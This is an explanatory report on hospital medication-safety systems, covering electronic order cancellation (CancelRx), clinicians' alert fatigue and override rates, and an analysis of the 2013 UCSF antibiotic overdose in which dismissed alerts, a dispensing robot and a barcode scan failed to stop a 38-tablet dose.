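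The search also can't identify which errors reached a patient. As Spector and colleagues describe it, the search covers orders and cancellations but not the nurse's record of which drugs she gave. If a nurse had injected the 30 units of insulin at 9:04, the doctor's cancellation at 9:06 would look the same in the log as one made before the injection.

A fall in the count may therefore mean that clinicians made fewer errors or that they caught fewer. Random assignment to a prompt doesn't resolve this ambiguity if the prompt changes how carefully people check an order afterwards. A new cancel function could even raise the count misleadingly, because a button that is easier to find would produce more retractions while protecting more patients.

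### Telling a pharmacy to stop

In a hospital, the doctor and the pharmacist usually work from the same order. Outside the hospital, the clinic's records and the pharmacy's software each hold a separate copy. If a doctor stops a patient's blood pressure tablets because they make her faint, the clinic's list will be correct, but the pharmacy will still have a valid prescription with refills and may go on supplying the tablets.

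Clinics used to rely on phone calls, faxes and patients to tell pharmacies that a drug had been stopped. For *CancelRx implementation* (2022), Watterson, Hernandez and colleagues watched pharmacists at three pharmacies of UW Health, a Wisconsin health system. Before UW Health adopted CancelRx, the electronic cancellation message, the researchers saw 13 cases in which a pharmacist learned that a doctor had stopped a drug. The patient mentioned it in five cases, the pharmacist worked it out from the patient's record in another five, and the clinic called or sent a note in only three. The paper cites an older finding that pharmacies later dispensed up to 5% of the drugs that prescribers had stopped, and that about a third of these cases carried a high risk of harm.

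CancelRx lets a clinic cancel a prescription electronically instead of phoning the pharmacy. When the doctor stops the drug in the clinic's records, the clinic's software sends a cancellation message over the network that carried the original prescription. The pharmacy's software looks for a prescription with the same electronic identifier. If it finds one, it blocks further supplies and sends the prescriber a confirmation. If it doesn't, a pharmacist can search by hand or reply "No Match Found", so that the clinic knows to follow up.

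At UW Health, when a doctor cancels a drug on the clinic's list, the system sends a cancellation message to the pharmacy unless the doctor opts out. Doctors therefore don't have to remember to notify the pharmacy separately.

*Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2022) compared the years before and after UW Health introduced the CancelRx message in October 2017. The study followed 49,129 prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and stimulants that clinics had stopped, and counted a cancellation as successful if the pharmacy's software also showed the drug as stopped within 72 hours.

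Their statistical model estimates an immediate improvement of 77.7 percentage points. The success rate had already climbed to about 30% and could rise by at most 70 points, so this figure can't be the simple difference between the two periods. Adjusting for the weekly number of cancellations may have inflated it. Two other studies that the researchers cite found success rates of 92.4% and 93% with CancelRx, so an increase from about 30% to about 90% is more believable.

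The study had no comparison group without CancelRx, but the improvement was large and sudden and held steady through the following year, so CancelRx was almost certainly the main cause.

The effect on patients is less clear, because the researchers measured pharmacy records rather than the drugs patients received. About four in five of the prescriptions were for drugs in Schedule II, a US legal category for medicines with a high potential for abuse. Federal law forbids refills on these, so a cancellation has no effect once the patient has collected the drug. The benefit should be greater for long-term medicines with many refills, such as the blood pressure tablets. The success rate for non-controlled drugs rose by 59 percentage points.

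Three months after the change, Watterson and colleagues saw 48 cancellations arrive by CancelRx, and many pharmacists complained about the number of messages. Some messages were for antibiotic courses or for prescriptions more than a year old and no longer valid, and one pharmacist called the messages "meaningless".

### How widely clinics and pharmacies use CancelRx

A prescription can be cancelled electronically only if both the prescriber's and the pharmacy's systems support it. In January 2018, 20.1% of prescribers and 28.6% of pharmacies in Connecticut had CancelRx switched on, according to the Connecticut Office of Health Strategy (2019). At those rates, a randomly paired prescriber and pharmacy would both have been able to use it only about 6% of the time. Prescribers without it used workarounds, which helps explain why *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new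 electronic prescriptions* found stop instructions in the text of new prescriptions.

Use of CancelRx has since grown far beyond that. *CancelRx case study* notes that the US government included CancelRx in its 2015 certification criteria for health software. The network company Surescripts removed its financial restrictions on the message in 2017. It counted 255.5 million CancelRx requests in 2024, about one for every ten electronic prescriptions it handled, and 277.8 million in 2025, an increase of 9%.

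These figures are the company's own counts of messages. They don't show what share of pharmacies can process a cancellation automatically, or how many messages arrived before the patient collected the drug.

### Making a cancellation count

A cancellation has to arrive before someone gives or hands over the drug. Holding new orders briefly would allow more time for this. But if a hospital held every drug order for 30 minutes, it would delay about 20 uncancelled orders for each cancelled one, based on the 4.7% retraction rate. That delay might be acceptable for a repeat prescription that the patient will collect tomorrow, but it would be dangerous for an urgent antibiotic.

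Checking an order sooner after signing leaves more time to cancel it, without delaying treatment. Doctors in the studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed said they usually spotted their errors when they looked over an order after signing it. A clear display of the orders just signed, with a cancel button beside each, would suit that habit. If the doctor can't recognise an error, a pharmacist has to catch it by reviewing the order promptly.

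The cancellation also has to reach every copy of the order. Pharmacists told Watterson and colleagues that automatic matching failed when a patient had moved a prescription to another pharmacy. The cancellation went to the old pharmacy, while the new one could go on supplying the drug. Similarly, a patient's list may show several prescriptions for the same drug at different doses, and stopping one leaves the others active.

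A cancellation that reaches every copy of an order also carries a risk, because it can be a mistake. One pharmacist checked the clinic's records after every CancelRx message to see whether the doctor had stopped the drug or was only tidying the list before renewing the prescription. Another wished that the messages gave a reason. A short one, such as "caused fainting" or "replaced by new dose", would help the pharmacist tell whether the drug was dangerous or the change was clerical, and might keep a patient from losing a medicine she still needs.

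Finally, the prescriber needs to know whether the cancellation worked. At UW Health, when the network can't deliver a cancellation message, it returns the task to clinic staff, who contact the pharmacy themselves. Without that step, the prescriber would see the drug stopped on her screen and assume the pharmacy had stopped it too.

A reply that confirms only that the pharmacy has closed the prescription can falsely reassure the clinic, because the patient may have collected a month's supply that morning. The reply would be more useful if it also gave the date the drug was last dispensed, so that the clinic would know whether to phone the patient and tell her to stop taking the tablets.

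## Why clinicians dismiss warnings

Cancelling an order only helps once someone has noticed the error. Alerts are meant to help doctors notice errors before signing, but doctors override most of them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, reports a pooled override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an older range of 49% to 96% from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues.

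Override rates at individual hospitals can differ widely from the pooled figure. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) found that prescribers on three English cardiology wards overrode 69% of 199 observed alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that doctors and other prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023.

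Some of this spread comes from how researchers count overrides. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many physicians who had apparently heeded an alert later prescribed the same thing. The researchers counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours, but a study that looked only at the first click would have counted the alert as a success.

### Too many alerts, or too much of the same alert

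Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. The first is overload, in which a doctor receives so many alerts, many of them useless, that she can't pick out the ones that matter. The second is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as she gets used to it. Overloaded doctors need fewer useless alerts, but if the problem is desensitisation, redesigning the same alerts might help.

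Researchers studied records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary care clinics in and around New York. The records included 326,203 drug alerts, which warned of interactions and allergies, and 1,266,325 clinical reminders about care such as flu vaccines and cholesterol tests. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

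The researchers could not judge the usefulness of 1.6 million messages one by one, so they counted repeats, which were messages that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts.

Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Neither the number of patients a clinician saw in a year nor the number of visits made a difference.

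If the extra reminders caused the 30% fall in acceptance, adding another could reduce the total number a clinician acts on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, she would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit. The median clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit.

But the study compared clinicians with one another, so ignoring reminders could also lead to more reminders and more repeats, since an ignored reminder may appear again at the patient's next visit. A randomised trial that Ancker and colleagues cite avoids this problem by varying how often health professionals received public health messages. Each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. That supports overload as a cause, although remembering a message is a different task from answering a drug alert.

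The 30% and 10% figures apply only to the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further. Acceptance of drug alerts was also lower when a larger share of them were repeats, but after adjustment the result was compatible with no effect.

To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders from the month each one started. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, peaked early and then dropped, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Two others rose slowly before declining, and three had no clear pattern.

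The results therefore fit overload better than desensitisation, but six reminders are a small sample and none of them concerned drugs. The clinics had also used the same software since 2003, so many of the clinicians may have grown used to pop-ups years before the study began. However, Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

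### A careful doctor would override most alerts too

Suppose 1,000 drug orders include 10 dangerous errors, and a check flags 90% of the errors and 10% of the 990 sound orders. It produces 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, so one alert in 12 is true. A doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override the 99 false ones, or about 92% of all alerts.

Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found nearly the same rate at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The rate alone doesn't show whether those doctors judged every alert correctly or read none of them. If only one order in 1,000 were dangerous, a doctor who made no mistakes would override 99% of the same check's alerts, about the same share as the prescribers in Alabama did.

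Overrides can also reflect a decision the doctor has already made. In the New York clinics, clinicians overrode 99.9% of repeated drug alerts for the same patient if they had overridden the alert the first time, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted it. A doctor who has already weighed an interaction and decided to monitor the patient has little reason to decide differently when the alert repeats.

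The clinician's training also seems to matter. Nurse practitioners in the clinics accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2%, and the gap remained after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners study less pharmacology and may therefore rely more on the software.

Even if doctors override nine in ten alerts, the ones they accept can still prevent errors. Almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts improved prescribing.

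Researchers have not agreed on how to measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how it measured alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which is at most a cause of fatigue. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after ruling out other explanations. Judging whether each response was appropriate would be slow, and a hospital whose doctors were already fatigued by alerts at the baseline might see no fall.

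Doctors who read alerts should override some kinds much more often than others, so similar override rates across all kinds suggest that doctors have stopped reading them. This seems to have happened with the allergy alerts in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as whichever one the software has preselected.

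Even careful doctors would produce this pattern if nearly all the alerts were false, because they would override nearly all of them whatever the reaction. Asking doctors directly avoids this ambiguity. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), 55% of the doctors and dentists who answered a survey at a Japanese university hospital said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and people who dislike alerts may have been more likely to reply. But 76% of respondents called the alerts useful, so the respondents were not simply people who wanted them removed.

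Some clinicians expect so little of their alerts that they don't find them tiring. One interviewee in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A hospital with such staff could have a very high override rate and no complaints.

### Whether the overrides were right

Reviewers have to compare each override with the patient's record to find out how many are mistakes. A team led by Karen Nanji studied overrides at a 793-bed hospital over three years. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, physicians there overrode 73.3% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate. That share varied widely by type of alert. Only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate when the alert suggested a different drug because of the patient's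 kidney function, compared with 26.4% for suggestions based on age.

Other hospitals have had quite different results for the same kinds of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that between 27% and 87.5% of overrides were appropriate for kidney alerts, and between 0% and 95% for interaction alerts. This is partly because alerts with the same label can follow very different rules. A kidney alert that proposes a safer drug deserves attention, but one that appears whenever an intensive care doctor orders potassium for a closely monitored patient usually doesn't.

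Few overrides lead to recorded harm. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the US government patient safety site PSNet, describes Wong and colleagues' review of more than 47,000 overrides in intensive care. The vast majority were appropriate, and the researchers identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides. In another intensive care study, summarised in PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, almost 90% of the overrides of maximum-dose alerts were appropriate. Insulin was the drug most often involved.

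Masud and colleagues cite a finding that an adverse drug event is six times as likely after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. The finding comes from a study of 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units, where reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Among patients who then received the drug, possible or definite harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones.

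The study found 56 harmful events, and the drug was only a possible cause in 52 of them. The two rates imply that about 43 of the 56 followed overrides the reviewers judged appropriate, because appropriate overrides were much more common. Most of the harm would probably have occurred even if the doctors had never overridden an alert inappropriately.

Incident reports, by contrast, start from cases where something went wrong. Takizawa and colleagues searched a Japanese national database for reports from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned both medication and alerts. In 13 of the 66 reports they found, someone had bypassed an alert. These cases confirm that people sometimes override correct warnings, but they can't show how often overrides cause harm, because nobody knows how many harmless overrides took place over the same period.

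### When a less sensitive check catches more errors

An alert prevents an error only if the check flags the error and the clinician heeds the alert:

errors caught = dangerous errors × sensitivity × share of true alerts heeded

The check in the earlier example flagged 9 of the 10 dangerous errors. Suppose a hospital replaces it with a narrower check that flags only 6 but raises a false alarm on 1% of sound orders instead of 10%.

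| Per 1,000 orders, 10 of them dangerous | Broad check | Narrow check |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 6 |
| False alerts | 99 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 38% |
| Errors caught if clinicians heed every true alert | 9 | 6 |
| Errors caught if they heed 20% of true alerts | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Errors caught if they heed 50% of true alerts | 4.5 | 3 |

If clinicians heed the same share of true alerts from both checks, the broad one catches more errors. The narrow check has two-thirds of the broad one's sensitivity, so it protects more patients only if clinicians heed its true alerts more than 1.5 times as often. For example, if they heed 20% of the true alerts from the broad check, they would have to heed more than 30% from the narrow one. If they heeded 50% from the narrow check, it would catch 3 errors, compared with 1.8 for the broad check at 20%.

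An increase of that size is plausible. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it deserves a response. Clinicians who behaved exactly this way would heed 8% of the broad check's alerts and 38% of the narrow one's. They would catch 0.75 errors with the broad check and 2.3 with the narrow one, about three times as many, even though the narrow check raises no alert for four errors.

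Real doctors are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly. Those who read every alert and recognise the true ones would do better with the broad check. Automation bias may also keep doctors from catching the four errors that the narrow check misses. If those four include the deadliest mistakes, comparing the number of errors would favour the wrong check. A hospital should therefore measure how its own clinicians respond before and after a change, and examine which errors are no longer flagged.

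Some alerts are so poor that a hospital can remove them with almost no loss of sensitivity. The calculation also leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that reducing false alarms always reduces sensitivity.

### Repairing alerts by hand

The simplest fix is to switch an alert off. The Japanese hospital in Takizawa's study turned off two interruptive alerts that doctors had ranked among the most annoying. One flagged orders containing a "powerful drug". The other appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, and warned that the hospital would be paid less for it. Without them, doctors had about 13,000 fewer interruptions a month.

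Doctors did not prescribe more of the powerful drugs afterwards, and the trend turned slightly downwards, but the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. This rise was statistically significant, although the study's abstract concludes that prescribing did not change significantly. The alert may have discouraged a few of these long prescriptions, which carry more risk of interactions.

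Takizawa and colleagues observed no harm to patients from the change, but they tracked prescribing rates and could easily have missed rare injuries. The main reason for retiring alerts is to get doctors to read the remaining ones more carefully, and their analysis can't show whether that happened.

A hospital's override rate can fall without staff paying more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they still accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the override rate falls from 93% to 86%. The pharmacists would save time but catch no more errors. To show that attention had improved, a hospital would need to measure how often staff heed the alerts it kept.

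Tiering keeps more of the alerts but lets only those about severe dangers interrupt the doctor, as Marcilly and colleagues advise. O'Sullivan and colleagues list tailoring alerts by severity or clinical relevance among the common fixes. Tiering is meant to address the problem seen at the Alabama hospital, where every allergy alert halted the order in the same way, whether the patient had once had a rash or had stopped breathing.

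A Boston hospital did roughly the reverse of this repair in 2015, when it replaced its own tailored software with a commercial system. Alerts increased about fivefold, and override rates rose for some types of alert. The new system also showed alerts at signing instead of during ordering, so the loss of tailoring may not explain the whole change. There is little evidence on how any of these repairs affect patients. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

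Allergy alerts perhaps offer the most room to reduce unnecessary warnings. At the Alabama hospital, only 9.7% of them involved the drug listed in the patient's allergy record. The rest involved related drugs, such as codeine for a patient whose record lists morphine. Many of the recorded reactions were nausea or vomiting, which are common side effects of opioids and usually not allergies. The alerts affected 9,111 patients, with an average of 11 alerts each.

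In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before. Masud and colleagues estimate that the software could suppress 52% to 70% of all allergy alerts on the assumption that these patients tolerate the drug. The lower figure is more defensible because it counts only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The higher figure also includes earlier doses, one of which may have caused the allergic reaction.

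Even the lower figure is an upper limit, because the researchers checked whether patients had received the drug, and some of those patients may have reacted badly to it. A safer rule would suppress the alert only if the patient had taken the drug since the allergy entry and the record showed no reaction afterwards. The researchers didn't switch off any alerts, so the study can't show how many the hospital would avoid or whether anyone would be harmed.

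A similar rule could deal with repeats. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians were more likely to override a genetic warning about a painkiller if the patient had used it before. They accepted the warning more often when more than 409 days had passed since the last prescription. The researchers suggest letting clinicians "snooze" the alert for a year, but they haven't tested this yet. A patient's kidney function or other medicines may change within that year, so a snooze should end early if they do.

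Some alerts are broken, and a hospital may not notice for years. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, excluding interaction and allergy alerts, at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, over six months of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

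The worst alert prompted doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. The cause was timing, since the alert appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished working on it. Another alert was meant to get nurses to arrange an assessment for suicidal patients, but it appeared for any patient with a past diagnosis of depression, even if they had come in for something else. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time.

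The team found these alerts by sorting them by number of overrides and plotting each one over time. A panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff then explained why people overrode them. The plots also showed three alerts that had recently surged. One of these, which warned that a patient was not under the right infection precautions, surged when the hospital ended universal masking after COVID-19, though technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic.

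This kind of search takes few resources because it uses reports that the record software already provides, and it focuses effort on the few alerts that cause most of the interruptions. But the study set out to find faulty alerts and did not measure whether correcting them made patients safer. Four of the eight most persistent problem alerts were there to meet legal or accreditation requirements, so the hospital could not simply switch them off.

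All these fixes take staff time, and they apply to whole categories of alert. Retiring an interaction alert removes it for frail patients as well as healthy ones, so some hospitals have tried prediction models that score each prescription separately.

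## The 2013 antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013, a doctor and a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) each dismissed a correct warning about the same antibiotic order. A 16-year-old patient then swallowed about 38 tablets instead of one. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived, according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016).

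Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF who sat in on the hospital's investigation and wrote a book about it, *The Digital Doctor*. In Perna's *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015), he says the hospital and the patient gave him permission, and that the doctor, nurse and pharmacists asked him to change their names. The people he interviewed already knew the outcome, so their reasons for each step may sound clearer than their thinking was at the time.

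### A dose field set to the wrong unit

The patient, whom Wachter calls Pablo Garcia, has a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and bowel symptoms. He came to UCSF's children's hospital on 26 July for a routine colonoscopy, according to *The Error*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*. His medicines for that evening included one dose of Septra, a common antibiotic.

Doctors usually prescribe for children by weight. They enter milligrams of drug per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), and the software multiplies this by the child's weight, which adds a step that can go wrong. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* cites a US database from 2006–2007 in which a third of children's medication errors involved the wrong dose or quantity, a significantly larger share than in adults.

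Jenny Lucca, the junior doctor looking after Garcia, first ordered his Septra by weight. A pharmacist then asked her to change the order to 160 mg. Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the software kept the dose field on whichever unit the doctor had used last. Lucca typed "160", meaning milligrams, and the software recorded 160 mg/kg.

Pfizer's *SEPTRA- trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole tablet* lists 160 mg of trimethoprim, one of the drug's two ingredients, in each double-strength tablet. The tablet count implies that Garcia weighed about 38.5 kg:

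- **Intended dose:** 160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 1 tablet
- **Recorded dose:** 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg, and 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38½ tablets

UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) rounds the number of tablets to 39. The number Lucca typed as the dose in mg/kg was the same as the strength of one tablet in mg, so Garcia received one tablet for every kilogram he weighed. To order a single tablet by weight, she would have had to enter about 4.2 mg/kg.

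This was a slip, because Lucca intended the right dose. It was hard to spot by rereading the number she had typed, because that was the number she meant to type.

### Two dismissed alerts

The software detected the overdose. According to Wachter in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Lucca received an alert that the order was an overdose and clicked out of it. The pharmacist received a second alert and did the same.

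Lucca had taken ten hours of computer training at UCSF and had used the same software at medical school. *The Doctor*, another chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, describes the alerts as a constant nuisance to her. One appeared even when she ordered Tylenol (paracetamol) every four hours for a feverish child. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), the overdose happened in large part because colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts".

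The timing probably mattered as well. Lucca had just changed the order at a pharmacist's request, so she had reason to believe the dose was now correct and the alert was wrong.

The hospital didn't let any order go straight from a doctor to a nurse. According to *The Pharmacist*, also from *The Digital Doctor*, the pharmacist Benjamin Chan had to approve every drug order for the children's wards that afternoon. The revised Septra order contained the number 160, as requested, which may have made it look right at a glance.

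Wachter reports that doctors at UCSF received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and pharmacists received 160,000, or roughly 1,000 and 5,300 a day. He doesn't say how many people shared them, so we can't tell how many Lucca or Chan dealt with on an ordinary shift. Bedside monitors in intensive care produced another 2.5 million alerts a month, but these were unrelated to drug orders.

Hospitals and software companies also have a motive to leave useless alerts in place. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary which found that developers were reluctant to remove alerts because they feared being liable if a patient was harmed without a warning.

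### Why the robot and the scanner found nothing wrong

After Chan approved the order, it went to a robot that UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot took tablets from the shelves, sealed them in barcoded packets and bound the packets with plastic rings. Garcia's single dose filled about half a dozen rings. According to Chan, quoted on the technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, the hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check on the robot, which it had bought for its accuracy, so technicians only sorted the packages by location.

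Carr thinks a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed something wrong with the order. That seems likely, but people have handled absurd quantities of a drug without questioning them. In PSNet's *Looking for Meds in All the Wrong Places*, a doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, which would have taken four vials. The nurse misread the dose as 8,000 mg and collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines. The patient died minutes after the infusion.

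Garcia's nurse normally worked elsewhere in the hospital and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. Wachter told Perna that the nurse found the order bizarre but assumed it must have passed through a robust safety system to reach her. When she scanned the barcodes, the scanner signalled that the order was correct, which ended her doubts.

Garcia also had an innocent reason to expect so many pills. Salber mentions that his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of them before the procedure. He swallowed them all, enough to fill half a cup, and the nurse told Wachter that she had thought what a good kid he was. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), staff discovered the error only when he became anxious and mildly confused and complained of tingling all over his body.

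The scanner worked as its designers intended. The packets matched the order because the robot had used that order to fill them. If the nurse had scanned only one tablet, the correct dose, the software would presumably have shown a mismatch.

If the doctor's screen is linked directly to the dispensing robot, the doctor in effect writes the label when entering the prescription. *Integrated electronic prescribing and robotic dispensing*, a case study of such a system, points out that this prevents copying mistakes. But the label also reproduces any mistake in the prescription, and outdated information passes through in the same way. *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* includes a patient who received twice the necessary amount of apixaban, a blood thinner, for two months because the automated dispensing followed a medication list that still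 showed the old dose.

### Checks that rely on one another

Garcia's order passed five points where a person or machine might have stopped it, but two of them could not have detected a wrong dose.

| Check | What it compared | Could it catch the wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | The order with a dose limit | Yes, if she read it |
| Pharmacist's approval, with a second alert | The order with the usual dose | Yes, if he read it |
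| Robot | The packets with the order | No |
| Nurse's own judgement | The pile of tablets with her experience | Yes, if she trusted it |
| Barcode scan | The packets with the order | No |

The other three depended on people who had reason to trust one another. A simple calculation shows how much protection this can cost. Suppose five people check an order in turn, and each of them working alone would miss one error in ten. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same error only once in 100,000 times:

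0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

Now suppose that the first person checks just as carefully, but the other four see that someone has already approved the order and miss seven errors in ten:

0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.024

About one error in 42 now reaches the patient. The first person alone would have let through one in ten, so the four extra checks reduce the errors by a factor of about four instead of 10,000. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for UCSF. The first check can also become less reliable if a doctor looks less carefully because she knows a pharmacist will review the order.

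The barcode scan may have done more harm than good in this case. It could not detect the error, and it led the only person who had noticed something odd to conclude that she was wrong.

Another case shows that people can each handle an order accurately and still pass on a fatal error. CRICO's *10-fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient, Death Results* (2011) describes a woman who arrived at a rehabilitation centre with a prescription for ten times her usual dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The software there didn't accept milligrams, so a doctor correctly converted the prescribed dose to 625 micrograms. Her usual dose was about 62. The pharmacist overrode a warning that the order exceeded the maximum daily dose and did not phone the doctor, and a nurse gave the drug.

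The woman's list of home medicines had the right number but no unit, and nobody checked the order against it. A check protects best when it uses information that didn't come from the order itself. One such check, which needs no software, is to ask a patient or parent, "How many of these do you usually take?"

After a patient died from ten times the maximum daily dose of a blood pressure drug, DeKalb Medical, a US hospital, introduced reforms meant partly to make staff rely less on technology. In PSQH's *Cutting Overridden Medication Safety Alerts at DeKalb Medical*, a senior nurse at the hospital says that staff had become "very task-oriented" when working with electronic records. Telling people to be more sceptical is unlikely to be enough, because Garcia's nurse was sceptical and the system gave her a false reason to set her doubts aside.

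### What a preview could have shown

A preview of Garcia's order could have read "Septra: 6,160 mg, 38½ tablets, one dose". Lucca would have needed no knowledge of antibiotics to see that this was not what she meant. The nurse had the same information from the heap of packets, but she didn't know what Lucca had intended. The tablet count is therefore most useful when the doctor sees it on screen before signing the order.

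A count helps less when someone believes the wrong dose is correct. The nurse who collected 32 vials of phenytoin thought the order was for 8,000 mg, which does take 32 vials. She needed a comparison with the usual dose, such as "10 times the usual amount". A preview for the doctor should include this comparison too, because some wrong doses don't require a startling number of tablets.

Some evidence suggests that help with arithmetic prevents errors. *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals*, a systematic review, includes studies in which online calculators improved prescribing where dosing was complex, as it is for children. One of these studies concluded that a calculator had eliminated high-risk errors. But UCSF's software multiplied 160 by Garcia's weight correctly, and the error was in the unit. A calculator would have helped Lucca only if it had also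 shown her the result in a form she could recognise as wrong.

A preview can also repeat an error from the patient's record. If someone records a 20 kg child's weight in pounds, the software may treat her as weighing 44 kg. A dose of 4 mg/kg then comes to 176 mg instead of 80 mg, and the higher total may look normal. Showing the weight beside the total would at least give the doctor a chance to notice the error.

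A dose field that made the slip less likely would be better still. The software could make the doctor choose the unit each time, or show the total in milligrams as she types. Wachter told UCSF about a visit to Boeing, where pilots spend thousands of hours testing a new cockpit while its engineers watch from behind them. If UCSF's doctors had been watched in the same way as they tested re-entering a dose after a pharmacist's query, one of them might well have made Lucca's mistake before a patient was involved.

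Hospitals can also look for such faults in their own records. Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues searched a children's hospital's orders and dosing alerts from June 2011 to May 2013 for very large overdoses. They reasoned that some dosing errors result from flaws in the system's design, so they used a test copy of the software to work out how the orders had come about. In a similar study summarised by PSNet, researchers reviewed all antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts and found that many overdoses had reached patients and caused symptoms. They used the results to refine the alerts and remove some useless ones.

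In the intensive care study of maximum-dose alerts, most overrides were appropriate, so a limit at the usual maximum will mostly interrupt doctors who have good reasons to exceed it. A second limit at ten times the usual dose would interrupt very few of them and would still have caught Garcia's order. It would miss a double dose, so it can only supplement the lower limit. The warning at the higher limit should also look different, so that a doctor who has learned to click past the ordinary ones has some reason to stop.

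How a doctor has to confirm an unusual dose also matters. *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing needs of children* describes a dosing tool that warns doctors when a dose is outside its limits and requires them to retype it to continue. The designers preferred this to requiring a reason, because a doctor with a good reason for a high dose may still have typed an extra zero.

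Retyping the dose would catch an extra zero, but it might not have caught Lucca's error, because she would have typed "160" again, the number she had in mind. If the software had asked her to type the total dose, she would have had to enter 6,160 mg for a boy who needed 160 mg.

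## Blocking an order or only flagging it

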